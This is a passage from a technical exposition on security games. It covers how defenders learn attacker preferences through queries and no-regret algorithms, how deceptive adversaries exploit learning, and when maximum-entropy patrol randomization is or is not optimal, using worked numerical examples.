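Narrow limits give better guarantees but leave the defender exposed to attackers just outside them. The choice of *c* = 0.34 relied on the assumption that the attacker values A at no more than 1.5 and B at no less than 3. If an attacker values them at 1.6 and 3, it attacks A and the defender loses 1.98, more than it could lose with an even patrol. This happens because the method places the patrol close to the point where an attacker at the edge of the intervals would switch targets. Intervals also allow each payoff to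 vary separately, so the worst case may be an attacker with an implausible combination of preferences, while a real attacker may lie slightly outside a single range.

Every limit is therefore a claim about the adversary, even though it involves no probabilities. Experts must supply the intervals, ε and β much as they supply a prior, and the methods do not show whether the figures are right. Maximin avoids claims about motives but still depends on the list of targets. If the two-target defender has overlooked a third target where an attack would make it lose 2, it can suffer that loss under any of these strategies, because none of them sends a guard there.

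## Learning about the adversary from repeated attacks

A defender who faces repeated attacks can replace some of the experts' guesswork with observation. The defender commits to a strategy, watches which target the adversary chooses, and adjusts. If the adversary knows the odds and picks its best target, each choice gives the defender some information about what the adversary wants.

### Learning by queries

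Suppose the defender in the two-target game faces a single adversary of type X but does not know its payoffs. Whatever the payoffs are, there is one value of *c* at which the adversary switches from attacking A to attacking B, and the defender can find it by repeated halving without working out the payoffs. The defender starts at *c* = 0.5 and sees an attack on B, so the switching point is lower. It then tries 0.25 (B), 0.125 (A), 0.1875 (A) and 0.219 (B). After these five attacks, it knows that the switching point is between 0.1875 and 0.219. It settles on 0.219 and loses 0.219 per attack from then on, compared with 0.75 under maximin.

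Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, extend this to larger games. They treat each commitment as a query that the follower answers with its best response. The leader's mixed strategies divide into regions, at most one for each follower action, and the same action is the best response throughout a region. Regions have flat boundaries, and a leader who knows them can use Conitzer and Sandholm's linear programs to find the best point in each region. Letchford and colleagues find the boundaries as follows:

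1. The leader tries random strategies until it has found a point in every region of reasonable size.
2. It assumes at first that each region could cover the whole space, so the assumed regions overlap.
3. It queries a point where two assumed regions overlap. The answer differs from the action of at least one of them. The leader then searches by halving along the line from this point to a known point in that region, until it finds a boundary.
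4. It queries points close to the one it has found to work out the angle of the boundary, and shrinks the assumed regions to fit. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no regions overlap.

With *K* pure strategies for the leader, *Q* actions for the follower and *b* bits of numerical precision, this takes on the order of

*FQ* log *Q* + *KQ*²*b*

queries, where 1/*F* is the smallest share of the space that a region can occupy. The first term can be enormous, because random sampling takes about *F* tries to hit such a region. In the two-target game, an adversary that values B a thousand times as highly as A attacks A only if *c* is below about 0.001.

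Security games have a structure that makes small regions easier to find. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia introduced a method that uses this structure in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* and describe it again in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*. The defender gives no coverage to any target that the adversary has not yet attacked. If the adversary then attacks a new target, the defender has found a point in a new region. If the adversary never attacks a new target, the defender would gain nothing by guarding the remaining targets. Within each region, the defender improves its strategy by a kind of random walk, which requires only knowing whether a given strategy still draws an attack on the same target. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of targets *n* and grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

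*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this method needs about *n*^6.5 *b* queries and reduces the number to *n*³*b*. For ten targets, this is about 3,000 times fewer, ignoring constants. The saving comes from how the defender tests whether an undiscovered target could draw attacks away from target *i*. The defender covers *i* as heavily as the known boundaries allow and leaves every undiscovered target open, which makes *i* as unattractive as possible and the undiscovered targets as attractive as possible. If the adversary still attacks *i*, no undiscovered target can draw attacks away from it anywhere within those boundaries.

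No such test exists for Stackelberg games in general. Peng and colleagues construct a game in which the follower has an action that is worth a great deal to the leader, but is a best response only if the leader mixes almost evenly over one particular half of its pure strategies. With 20 pure strategies, there are 184,756 possible halves, and a query about one reveals almost nothing about the rest. They prove that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with *K* whatever method the leader uses.

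Existing records can replace queries only if the defender has varied its strategy in the past. A patrol that has always used *c* = 0.5 will have seen X attack B every time. It can predict the next attack perfectly, but it cannot tell whether X would still attack B at 0.25. Sinha, Kar and Tambe use this point in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* to explain why, in earlier work, models that predicted attacks accurately led to poor patrols. The defender needs data on how attackers respond to many different strategies, not just many attacks against a few.

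Query learning also relies on every answer being correct. If X mistakenly attacks A at the first query, the defender concludes that the switching point is above 0.5 and never searches below 0.5 again.

### Regret against a sequence of attackers

A defender may face a different attacker each time, with no fixed pattern to learn. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, assume that each attacker belongs to one of *L* known types, but that the types can arrive in any order, including the worst one for the defender. They judge the defender by its regret after *T* attacks:

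*R*(*T*) = max over *x* of Σₜ *u*(*x*, *a*ₜ) − E[ Σₜ *u*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ],

where *a*ₜ is the attacker at time *t*, *x*ₜ is the defender's strategy and *u* is the defender's payoff once the attacker has responded. This is a different benchmark from minimax regret. It compares the defender with the best single strategy it could have used throughout, chosen after seeing the whole sequence. A method is called no-regret if *R*(*T*)/*T* approaches zero as *T* grows.

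There are infinitely many strategies to compare, and the defender's payoff jumps wherever a type switches targets. Balcan and colleagues get around this by considering only the corners of the regions, since the best fixed strategy is always at a corner or extremely close to one. In the two-target game with types X and Y, the corners are 0, 0.2, 0.75 and 1, and the defender avoids the tie at 0.2 by staying just above it. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, it can calculate what every corner would have earned. It gives each corner a weight, reduces the weights of those that would have done badly, and chooses its next strategy with probabilities proportional to the weights. The regret is at most of order

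√(*Tn*²*L* log *nL*).

If the defender sees only which target was attacked, it must use some randomly chosen days to try strategies that help it tell the types apart. At *c* = 0.5, X attacks B and Y attacks A, so the defender can infer the type from the target. At *c* = 0.8, both attack B, and the defender learns nothing about how common each type is. The regret bound rises to order *T*^(2/3) *nL* log^(1/3)(*nL*), so halving the guaranteed average regret takes eight times as many attacks instead of four.

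Without the list of attacker types, the defender's regret can grow in proportion to *T*. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a game in which the defender avoids a loss only if its coverage falls within an interval that depends on the attacker's type. The first attacker's interval is one half of the full range, the second's is one half of the first's, and so on, with each half chosen by a coin toss. The defender guesses wrong half the time and expects to lose *T*/2. Some coverage lies in all the intervals, so the best fixed strategy loses nothing and the defender's expected regret is also *T*/2.

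### Why the learner has to randomize

Suppose the defender plays the Bayesian optimum for the frequencies of X and Y it has seen so far, which is *c* = 0.2 if more than three quarters of past attackers were of type X and *c* = 0.75 otherwise. A group that knows this rule and can send either type sends Y whenever the defender is about to choose 0.2 and X whenever it is about to choose 0.75. Play then repeats in cycles of four attacks, in which the defender loses 0.75 to each of three X attackers and 2.4 to one Y attacker. The defender's average loss is 1.16, but it would have been only 0.75 if the defender had kept to either strategy throughout.

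Chen, Ji and Han (2026), in *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, prevent this by adding random noise to the observed frequencies before each round, then using DOBSS to find the best strategy for the altered frequencies. Near the threshold, the group can no longer predict whether the defender will choose 0.2 or 0.75. The attacker still sees the chosen strategy before picking a target, so the noise only has to make that strategy unpredictable to whoever decides which type to send.

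Chen and colleagues prove that regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*. Their method avoids listing all the corners, whose number can grow exponentially, although DOBSS can still be slow. They assume the defender knows the payoffs of every attacker type and learns the attacker's type after each round, so only the order in which the types arrive is unknown.

### An algorithm that needs no model of the attacker

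*Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) does not use a list of attacker types. The attacker may be rational, careless or malicious, and may change its behaviour in response to earlier patrols. The defender has *m* guards for *n* targets and doesn't need to know its losses in advance. The attacker hits up to *w* targets at a time, and the defender sees only what happens at the targets it guards.

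This is enough because a guard's contribution is the harm it prevents. Once the attacker has chosen its targets, the loss with no guards at all is fixed, so the defender only has to maximize what its guards save. The algorithm, FPL-UE ("Follow the Perturbed Leader with Uniform Exploration"), keeps a running estimate of how much a guard would have saved at each target so far. Each day it takes these steps:

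1. With a small probability γ, it explores. It picks one of the *n* targets at random and uses a patrol that covers it.
2. Otherwise, it adds a random amount, 1/η on average, to the estimate for each target. It then uses the patrol whose targets have the highest total.
3. It records what the guards saved at the targets they covered.
4. It divides each saving by the probability that the target had a guard that day, and adds the result to the estimate. If a target has a guard one day in ten, an attack stopped there counts ten times, to make up for the attacks nobody saw.

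The probability in step 4 is hard to calculate, so the algorithm reruns the first two steps as a simulation until they select the target. The average number of runs this takes is the required multiplier. The algorithm stops after at most *M* runs to keep the simulation short.

The two kinds of randomness do different jobs. Exploration ensures that the defender visits every target now and then, so it cannot remain ignorant of attacks on a place it has written off. The noise in step 2 stops an adaptive attacker from working out the next patrol from the record. Xu and colleagues' regret bound shows what each costs:

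*R*(*T*) ≤ γ*wT* + 2*Tm* e^(−*M*γ/*n*) + *m*(ln *n* + 1)/η + η*wT* min(*m*, *w*).

The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the error from stopping the simulation early. The third is the loss from adding noise, and the fourth is the loss from adding too little, because a single day's result can then change the next patrol. With the best settings, the total is of order √(*mwT* min(*m*, *w*) log *n*).

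The proof has a gap. One day's savings add up to at most *w*, but the proof applies this limit to the estimates, which can be many times larger after the division in step 4. With one guard and one attack a day, more exploration repairs the argument and average regret still falls to zero, but the bound is multiplied by about √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In the long run, such a learner does at least as well as maximin. If a fraction *f* of attacks in the two-target game are on A, always guarding A loses 1 − *f* on average and always guarding B loses 3*f*. The smaller of these losses is never more than 0.75.

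It may do no better, however, because the benchmark holds the attacks fixed, whereas Balcan and colleagues consider how the same attackers would have responded to another strategy. Suppose play against X settles at *c* = 0.2, with X attacking A a quarter of the time. X is indifferent between the targets, and the defender has no regret, because it would lose 0.75 on average whichever target it guarded. Yet it would lose only 0.21 if it openly committed to *c* = 0.21.

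Xu and colleagues also prove that, if the guards can cover any *m* of the *n* targets, FPL-UE saves nearly *m*/*n* of what a defender who foresaw every attack could save. This guarantee adds little, because a patrol that covers all targets equally often guards each with probability *m*/*n* and saves the same fraction without learning.

The simulations are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues used 100 targets, ten guards and 1,000 rounds, with five kinds of attacker. An earlier version of the algorithm, without step 1, failed to converge against the attacker that kept attacking the same targets and the one that responded to the defender's past patrols. FPL-UE converged against both. It also nearly matched a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs and fitted a quantal response model to all past attacks. That defender did slightly better against attackers who chose at random or by quantal response,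 and slightly worse against the one that responded to past patrols. Each published comparison shows a single random game, though Xu and colleagues report the same general trend in the others.

### Starting from a model and then learning

A learner with no prior knowledge of the adversary performs badly at first, while an equilibrium strategy works from the first day but does not improve. *Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games*, by Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld, presents hybrids of the two in a model of border patrol. Smugglers prefer some zones to others and cross where they expect to gain most, given the history of patrols. The defender has an estimate of these preferences and sees only the smugglers it catches. Each hybrid learns using EXP3, a standard no-regret method.

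| Hybrid | How it uses the estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|
| COMB1 | Starts EXP3 as if it had already played many rounds against an equilibrium attacker |
| COMB2 | Plays the equilibrium with 10% exploration, then switches permanently to EXP3 once EXP3 appears to do better |
| COMB3 | Switches back and forth to whichever has the better estimated record |
| COMB4 | Does the same with three different equilibria, as if three experts had each supplied a model |

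With eight zones and one patrol, choosing at random catches 12.5 per cent of smugglers. The equilibrium strategy did worse than random choice when estimates of the smugglers' preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be wrong by 0.15 or more. With errors of up to 0.1, the hybrids COMB2, COMB3 and COMB4 beat both EXP3 and the equilibrium strategy for about the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, and COMB4 did best. EXP3 had caught up by the end. When the smugglers' preferences changed every 200 rounds, the hybrids adapted before the next change and did slightly better than EXP3 overall.

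The model's value depended on the number of patrols. With 20 zones and two patrols, EXP3 caught almost twice as many smugglers as the flawed equilibrium strategy and also beat every hybrid. With eight patrols, the flawed strategy beat EXP3 because small errors rarely changed which zones were worth covering. An exact equilibrium strategy remained best even after 10,000 rounds, as long as preferences stayed the same.

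Other hybrids also start from a collection of models. Pan and Zhu (2021) study zero-sum games whose payoffs are unknown and change over time. Their learner uses several imperfect models of the game as side information, and they prove that its average regret still goes to zero. *Playing Repeated Stochastic Security Games Against Non-Stationary Attackers* (2025) considers an attacker who switches without warning among five known patterns of behaviour. The defender works out a policy for each pattern in advance and updates its beliefs about which pattern it faces. In 200-round simulations, this method earned more than a version of EXP3 designed for changing conditions. The comparison favours this method, because every attacker followed one of the five patterns.

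### When attacks are rare or very costly

Learning requires attacks, and some of them will succeed. In the five-query search above, the defender loses 6.03 in total, mostly because two of the queries expose A. With maximin, the defender would have lost 3.75. Searching gives a lower total loss than maximin only from the tenth attack onward. A ranger may face ten attacks within a week, but an airport may never face that many.

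Blum and colleagues give a case in which even one query can lose the defender more than it saves. A defender has one guard for two targets and loses *D* from a successful attack on the first and 1 from a successful attack on the second. The adversary is equally likely to value the first target twice as highly as the second or to value both the same. Guarding the first target with probability 2/3 is enough to divert both types to the second. Any query that tells the types apart has to use a lower probability, which exposes the defender to an expected loss of at least *D*/3 if the adversary prefers the first target. If the adversary values both the same, the defender can switch to guarding each target half the time and save 1/6 per attack. Averaged over the two types, the query loses about *D*/6 and saves 1/12 per later attack, so it is worthwhile only if the defender expects more than about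 2*D* attacks.

Klíma and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend learning for border control, cyber security and urban policing, where attacks are frequent and each one does limited harm, and models built by experts for terrorism. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, think that even in cyber security a defender can rarely get enough contact with real attackers, so they let it practise against simulated ones. This avoids the damage from real attacks, but the defender must decide how the simulated attackers behave, so it learns to respond to its own assumptions.

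### When the adversary pretends

An adversary who knows that the defender is learning may attack a worse target now to get a weaker defence later. Suppose X behaves like type Y throughout the five-query search. The defender concludes that the switching point is just below 0.75 and settles on *c* = 0.75. X can then attack B without revealing its type, because Y would be indifferent between the targets at that point. X gets 3 from each later attack instead of 0.875. It gives up only about 1.1 during the search and recovers this with the next attack. The defender loses 0.75 per attack instead of 0.219, which is no better than maximin.

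An adversary can do more harm by pretending to be less dangerous than it is. If Y behaves like X during the search, the defender settles on 0.219. Y can then attack A, and the defender loses 2.34 on average.

Letchford and colleagues rule out deception by assuming that a new follower arrives in each round or that the follower cares only about the current one. This assumption may be reasonable for poachers who act independently, since one who passes up a good site to mislead the defender bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with rivals. It is a poor assumption for a smuggling cartel, which can spread the loss over many crossings.

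No-regret learning partly protects against deception. FPL-UE does not infer what the attacker wants, and its guarantee holds even when the attacker is pretending. If Y drops the pretence and keeps attacking A, the estimates for A rise and the guards return. Over many attacks, deception cannot push the average loss much above the maximin level. But the guarantee covers only the average, so it offers little protection against an adversary who behaves harmlessly for months to prepare for a single attack. It also does not prevent the first deception, in which X leaves the defender at its maximin loss with no regret.

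## When maximum randomness is the optimal strategy, and when it is not

In their 2009 paper on policy randomization and the Bayesian method, Paruchuri and colleagues argue, with an example, that being as random as possible can also be the leader's best commitment if the adversary's payoffs are "balanced" over its actions.

### A game in which uniform play is best

The defender and the adversary each pick one of *n* actions. The defender gets 1 if they pick the same one and −1 if they don't, and the adversary gets the opposite. A patrol and a burglar choosing among *n* houses would fit this description. If the defender picks action *j* with probability *x*ⱼ and the adversary picks *j*, the defender's expected payoff is

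*x*ⱼ − (1 − *x*ⱼ) = 2*x*ⱼ − 1.

The adversary knows the probabilities and picks the action with the smallest one, so the defender gets

min over *j* of 2*x*ⱼ − 1.

The smallest of *n* probabilities is at most 1/*n*, and it equals 1/*n* only if all *n* are equal. The uniform strategy is therefore the best commitment, with a payoff of 2/*n* − 1, and it also has the most entropy.

The same conclusion holds for any zero-sum game in which every row and column of the payoff table has the same average, *v*. A defender who plays uniformly gets *v* whatever the adversary does, and no strategy can guarantee more, because an adversary who plays uniformly always holds the defender to *v*.

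Few real sites are balanced in this sense. Pita and colleagues point out that an attack on one part of an airport may cause economic damage while an attack on another may kill people, so they want police to guard the second part more often. The two-target game is unbalanced even against type Y, because a successful attack on A harms the defender three times as much as one on B.

Paruchuri and colleagues nevertheless advise any defender who has no model of the adversary, or whose information about it is "quite corrupted", to maximize randomness subject to constraints on quality. These constraints might concern time, fuel, or whether people can use the result. For example, an airport cannot randomize its flight schedule.

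The example shows that uniform play is best when the defender's options are alike, which does not support advice this broad. A defender who knows nothing about the adversary may still know that its own options differ. In the two-target game, the losses of 3 and 1 are facts about the defender. Using only those losses, a maximin patrol limits its average loss to 0.75, while an even patrol can lose 1.5 on average.

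### The game that entropy solves

The example also has no reward threshold. A threshold often rules out the uniform policy, and which remaining policy is most random then depends on how the defender measures randomness. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) explain in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that Shannon's entropy is the right measure against one particular kind of adversary, a result they trace to work by Topsøe in 1979.

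This adversary is a forecaster. Before the defender acts, it states a probability *q*(*a*) for each action *a*, and it loses −log₂ *q*(*a*) if the defender then takes action *a*. It loses 1 bit if it gave that action a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it said 1/4, and an infinite amount if it said zero. If the defender's policy is *p*, the forecaster's expected loss is

−Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *q*(*a*) = *H*(*p*) + Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ [*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)].

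The last sum is the relative entropy of *p* and *q*, which is never negative and is zero only if *q* = *p*. A forecaster who knows the policy will therefore report *q* = *p* and lose *H*(*p*). A defender who wants to maximize that loss should choose the allowed policy with the most entropy.

A forecaster that knows only the defender's reward threshold can limit its average loss to the entropy of the maximum-entropy policy. In the three-route example, the routes earn 10, 6 and 2, and the defender needs an average of 8. The maximum-entropy policy chooses them with probabilities 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. A forecaster that states these probabilities loses 0.70 bits if the patrol takes route 1, 1.90 if it takes route 2 and 3.11 if it takes route 3. Each step to a worse route lowers the defender's reward by 4 and raises the forecaster's loss by about 1.20 bits. Any policy with an average reward of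 8 therefore makes the forecaster lose 1.30 bits on average, and any policy with a higher reward makes it lose less. The defender can guarantee a loss of 1.30 bits and the forecaster can prevent a larger one, so neither can do better. Grünwald and Dawid show that the same holds under very general conditions for any closed set of policies that includes all mixtures of its members.

Some attackers resemble this forecaster. An attacker who identifies the patrol's route by asking yes-no questions about groups of routes needs roughly −log₂ *q*(*a*) questions, where *q*(*a*) is the probability it assigned to the actual route *a* when planning. Another might divide its forces among the routes in proportions *q*, and its payoff might fall by the same amount each time the force on the patrol's route is halved. An attacker with a single bomb does not resemble the forecaster.

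Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other adversaries by defining an entropy for every loss function as the smallest expected loss that an adversary who knows the policy can achieve. For an adversary who makes one guess and loses 1 if it is wrong, this entropy is 1 minus the largest probability in the policy. In the balanced game above, it is 2*x*ⱼ − 1, where *j* is the least likely action. In the two-target game against type Y, it is minus the larger of 3(1 − *c*) and *c*, so the patrol that maximizes it is the maximin patrol. Each zero-sum game therefore has its own measure of randomness, and a defender who maximizes Shannon entropy is in effect preparing for a forecaster. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor oppose maximizing entropy, and they warn that worst-case methods also have problems.

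### Adversaries who ambush, search or evade

Three simpler adversaries show how much the choice of measure matters. An ambusher picks one route and succeeds if the patrol takes it. A searcher tries routes one at a time until it finds the patrol. An evader picks one route and succeeds if the patrol is somewhere else. All three know the patrol's policy. The four policies below all earn an average reward of 8.

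| Policy | Route probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Ambusher's chance of success | Searcher's average number of guesses | Evader's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 1.30 | 0.616 | 1.5 | 0.884 |
| CRLP and BRLP | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.833 |
| Two main routes | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Routes 1 and 2 only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

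To earn an average of 8, the patrol must make its probability of taking route 1 at least 0.5 higher than its probability of taking route 3. The ambusher can therefore always succeed at least half the time. The patrol limits the ambusher to exactly half by splitting its time equally between routes 1 and 2, which is the policy with the least entropy in the table.

CRLP and BRLP give the best policy against the evader. If every route has a probability of at least *m*, route 1 needs at least 0.5 + *m*, so the three probabilities add up to at least 0.5 + 3*m* and *m* cannot be more than 1/6. CRLP reaches this limit. The maximum-entropy policy is more random but less secure, because it leaves the evader a route that the patrol takes with a probability of only 0.116, compared with 0.167 under CRLP.

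CRLP does well here because β sets a minimum probability for every action. For a single choice, using the largest β that the reward threshold allows makes the smallest probability as large as possible. BRLP does the same for the drone's next move in every state it visits. Paruchuri and colleagues devised both methods as quick substitutes for the entropy program, but they are the better choice for a defender who wants to stop an evader from exploiting the least likely move.

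The searcher needs 1.5 guesses on average against all four policies because the rewards are evenly spaced. The searcher tries the routes in order of reward, each worth 4 less than the one before, so the defender's average reward determines the average number of guesses. The searcher has to try the right route, whereas the adversary in the 2006 experiments could stop when only one possibility remained.

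Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, studied this kind of search for codebreakers who try one key after another. If the entropy *H* is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses satisfies

*E*[*G*] ≥ 2^*H*/4 + 1.

Entropy gives more protection against a searcher than the argument from yes-no questions suggests. With 8 bits of entropy, the searcher needs at least 65 guesses on average, whereas an adversary who can ask yes-no questions about groups of actions may need only 8. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) raises the lower bound on guesses by a factor of about 1.47 (4/e) when the entropy is large.

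Massey also proved that low entropy does not imply few guesses. Suppose a defender takes one action with probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 9,999 others. The entropy is only 0.21 bits, but a searcher needs 51 guesses on average. This average is a poor measure of security, because the first guess is right 99 per cent of the time. Malone and Sullivan's *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy* objects to using average guesses at all for this reason.

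They also consider an adversary who has to guess a long sequence of independent choices, such as a month of patrol routes, all at once. With *n* choices, the average number of guesses grows roughly as 2^(*nR*), where

*R* = 2 log₂ (√*p*₁ + √*p*₂ + …).

*R* is a Rényi entropy and is at least as large as Shannon's entropy. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012) shows that Shannon's entropy describes the average logarithm of the number of guesses. For the three routes, *R* is highest at probabilities of about 0.63, 0.24 and 0.13, so the maximum-entropy policy is close to the best one against this adversary.

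Entropy is a weaker guide to the risk from a single guess. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) cites a proof by Smith that entropy and single-guess risk can rank the same leaky systems differently. High entropy does put some limit on an ambusher's success, through Fano's inequality. With three routes and 1.30 bits of entropy, the ambusher can succeed at most about 64 per cent of the time.

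High entropy helps against an adversary who has to find the patrol, but it puts almost no limit on how often an evader, who has to avoid the patrol, can succeed. Suppose a patrol chooses evenly among 99 of its 100 routes and never takes the other one. Its entropy is 6.63 bits out of a possible 6.64, yet an evader who takes the unused route always succeeds.

The 2006 paper includes both kinds of threat. An attacker has to know where the drone will be to shoot it down, but only where it won't be to attack a food convoy unseen. Paruchuri and colleagues mention adversaries of the second kind, who do harm "by avoiding the UAVs' route". A bomber driving into an airport also wants to avoid the checkpoints, so entropy is a poor measure for the problem that made randomized security well known.

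### What a wrong assumption costs

The two-target game adds unequal losses. The table compares four patrols and what each relies on.

| Strategy | Coverage of A | Entropy (bits) | Loss against X | Loss against Y | What the defender relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.5 | The targets are alike |
| Minimax regret | 0.6125 | 0.96 | 0.6125 | 1.1625 | The adversary is X or Y, and the defender's losses are right |
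| Maximin | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | The defender's losses are right |
| Best commitment against X | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 2.4 | The adversary is X |

A defender who tailors its commitment to X loses 0.55 less than with maximin if the adversary is X, but 1.65 more if the adversary is Y. Patrolling evenly without a model is safer than relying on the wrong one, because the even patrol never loses more than 0.75 above what a defender who knew the type could have achieved.

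Even so, none of the earlier criteria would select the even patrol in this game. The maximin strategy has a smaller worst loss, the minimax regret strategy has a smaller worst regret, and for any probability of X, either the maximin strategy or the tailored commitment does at least as well on average.

An even patrol is easier to justify if the defender doubts its own loss figures. Suppose the figures of 3 and 1 may be swapped between the targets, and the attacker knows the truth and wants to do as much harm as possible. With *c* = 0.75, the defender loses 0.75 if the figures are right. If they are swapped, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 2.25. An even patrol loses 1.5 in both cases. To minimise its average loss, the defender should still use its figures as long as they are more likely to be right than swapped. It has a reason to patrol evenly only if they are no more likely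 to be right than swapped, or if it insists on limiting its worst-case loss.

A defender who cares about averages should therefore ignore "quite corrupted" information only when it is very corrupted. It also matters which information is corrupted. Doubts about the adversary's motives are a reason to use maximin, while doubts about which target matters more are a reason to treat the targets equally.

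### Entropy as protection against changed rewards

Research on reinforcement learning offers a different argument for entropy. Many learning programs maximize expected reward plus α times entropy, where α is a fixed weight, instead of setting a reward threshold. In the three-route example, an α of about 4.8 gives the same policy as the threshold of 8, if entropy is measured with natural logarithms.

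Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this total equals the least reward the policy would earn if an adversary who knew the policy could change the rewards within a certain set. The policy with the highest total is therefore the best one against that adversary.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give a more useful description of the set. Let π(*a*) be the policy's probability for action *a*, π₀(*a*) its probability under the uniform policy, and Δ(*a*) the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for *a*. The adversary can choose any changes that satisfy

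Σ π₀(*a*) *e*^(Δ(*a*)/α) ≤ 1.

The worst change for the defender is

Δ(*a*) = α ln [π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)].

This lowers the reward of every action the defender takes more often than a uniform policy would, and raises the reward of every action it takes less often. With the three routes, the adversary takes 2.95 off route 1, and adds 1.05 to route 2 and 5.05 to route 3. Each route then earns 7.05, so the defender has no reason to prefer one to another, as is typical of an equilibrium. This indifference also means that the policy earns at least 7.05 on average after any change in the set.

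Eysenbach and Levine's condition leaves out π₀, and Brekelmans and colleagues show that this leads to odd conclusions. The unchanged rewards no longer satisfy the condition, and the worst case for the defender is an increase in rewards. In the example, the adversary would raise the reward of every route to 12.32. Eysenbach and Levine also suggested in an appendix that a larger weight on entropy might make a policy less robust. Once the condition includes π₀, a larger weight allows a wider set of reward changes, as one would expect, but lowers the defender's guaranteed reward.

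Even the corrected set describes most attacks poorly. If the adversary lowers the reward of one route by any amount and leaves the others alone, the sum in the condition is greater than 1. The set therefore excludes every change that only lowers rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues say that the adversary has to balance decreases with increases in each state, but someone who shoots at a drone on one route does not make the other routes more rewarding.

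Suppose the defender loses *D* if the ambusher is on its route, and can now choose any average reward. Its expected payoff is its average reward minus *D* times the probability of its most likely route. The best policy is always to take route 1 if *D* is below 4, to split the time evenly between routes 1 and 2 if *D* is between 4 and 12, and to use all three routes equally if *D* is above 12. The maximum-entropy policy for the threshold of 8 is not the best for any value of *D*. When *D* = 8, its expected payoff is 3.07, compared with 4 for the even split between two routes and 3.33 for the uniform policy.

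Eysenbach and Levine's experiments do show practical benefits. In one simulation, two robots learned to put a peg in a hole, one trained with the entropy term and one without. The researchers then searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both robots succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the robot trained with the entropy term succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one. Neither could cope with larger movements.

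These are disturbances to a physical task, and having several ways to complete it obviously helps. The experiments do not involve an opponent who looks for the least guarded place. Eysenbach and Levine warn that entropy may not protect against more conventional sets of disturbances, and that the user still has to choose the weight.

A defender could in principle choose rewards for which entropy maximization returns π\*, the policy with the best worst-case reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that such rewards exist for any set of reward functions. The defender can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability under π\* and give entropy a weight of 1. In the two-target game, rewards of ln 0.75 for guarding A and ln 0.25 for guarding B give the maximin patrol. The defender must already know π\* to set these rewards, so the theorem does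 not remove the need to model the attack.

### When nobody can list the attacks

Most of these objections depend on knowing what the adversary might do and how much harm that would cause. The operators of the surveillance drone don't know this, so they cannot use maximin. They can still list the drone's moves, which is all they need to use entropy.

A symmetry argument supports maximum randomness in this situation. Suppose the operators have no reason to think any of the drone's moves is special to an attacker, so that for every attack they consider possible, they also consider possible every version of it with the drone's moves relabelled. For example, if one attacker might exploit flights to the north, another might exploit flights to the east in the same way.

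Let *W*(*p*) be the drone's expected payoff from policy *p* under the worst of these attacks. Relabelling the moves in *p* does not change *W*, because it leaves the set of attacks unchanged. *W* is also concave, because the payoff under each attack is linear in *p* and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Averaging *p* over all relabellings gives the uniform policy, which by concavity does at least as well as *p*. The uniform policy is therefore best in the worst case, and the operators do not need to know how much they stand to lose or whether the attacker is a forecaster, an ambusher, a searcher or an evader.

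This argument supports the 2009 advice better than the balanced game does, because the operators do not need to know any payoffs. The patrol whose two losses might be reversed is a small example.

The argument no longer applies when the operators also require a minimum reward that the uniform policy does not meet. The rewards make the moves unequal, so the best policy depends on the attacker, as with the three routes. The maximum-entropy policy is then a compromise, and in the table it is neither the best nor the worst against the ambusher or the evader.

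Operators who are particularly worried about evaders can improve on the maximum-entropy policy by setting a minimum probability for every move and maximizing entropy under that added constraint. The constraint is linear in the visit frequencies, so the problem remains concave. With a minimum of 0.14, the three routes get probabilities of 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The evader's chance of success falls from 0.884 to 0.86, while the average reward is still 8 and the entropy falls only from 1.30 to 1.29 bits.

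Symmetry also depends on how the operators describe the drone's moves. If it can fly in four directions, the uniform policy sends it north a quarter of the time. If the operators count flying north at high and low altitude as two separate moves, it goes north two times in five. Grünwald and Dawid note a similar problem for continuous quantities, where the entropy of a distribution depends on the chosen baseline measure. The operators therefore have to make an assumption about the unknown attacker, namely which moves the attacker would regard as equivalent.

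## What the adversary can observe, and why it matters

Policy randomization and Stackelberg games both assume that the adversary knows the defender's probabilities but not what was drawn on a given day. An adversary knows less than this if it has never watched the patrols, and more if it passes a checkpoint on the way to its target.

### When the adversary cannot watch

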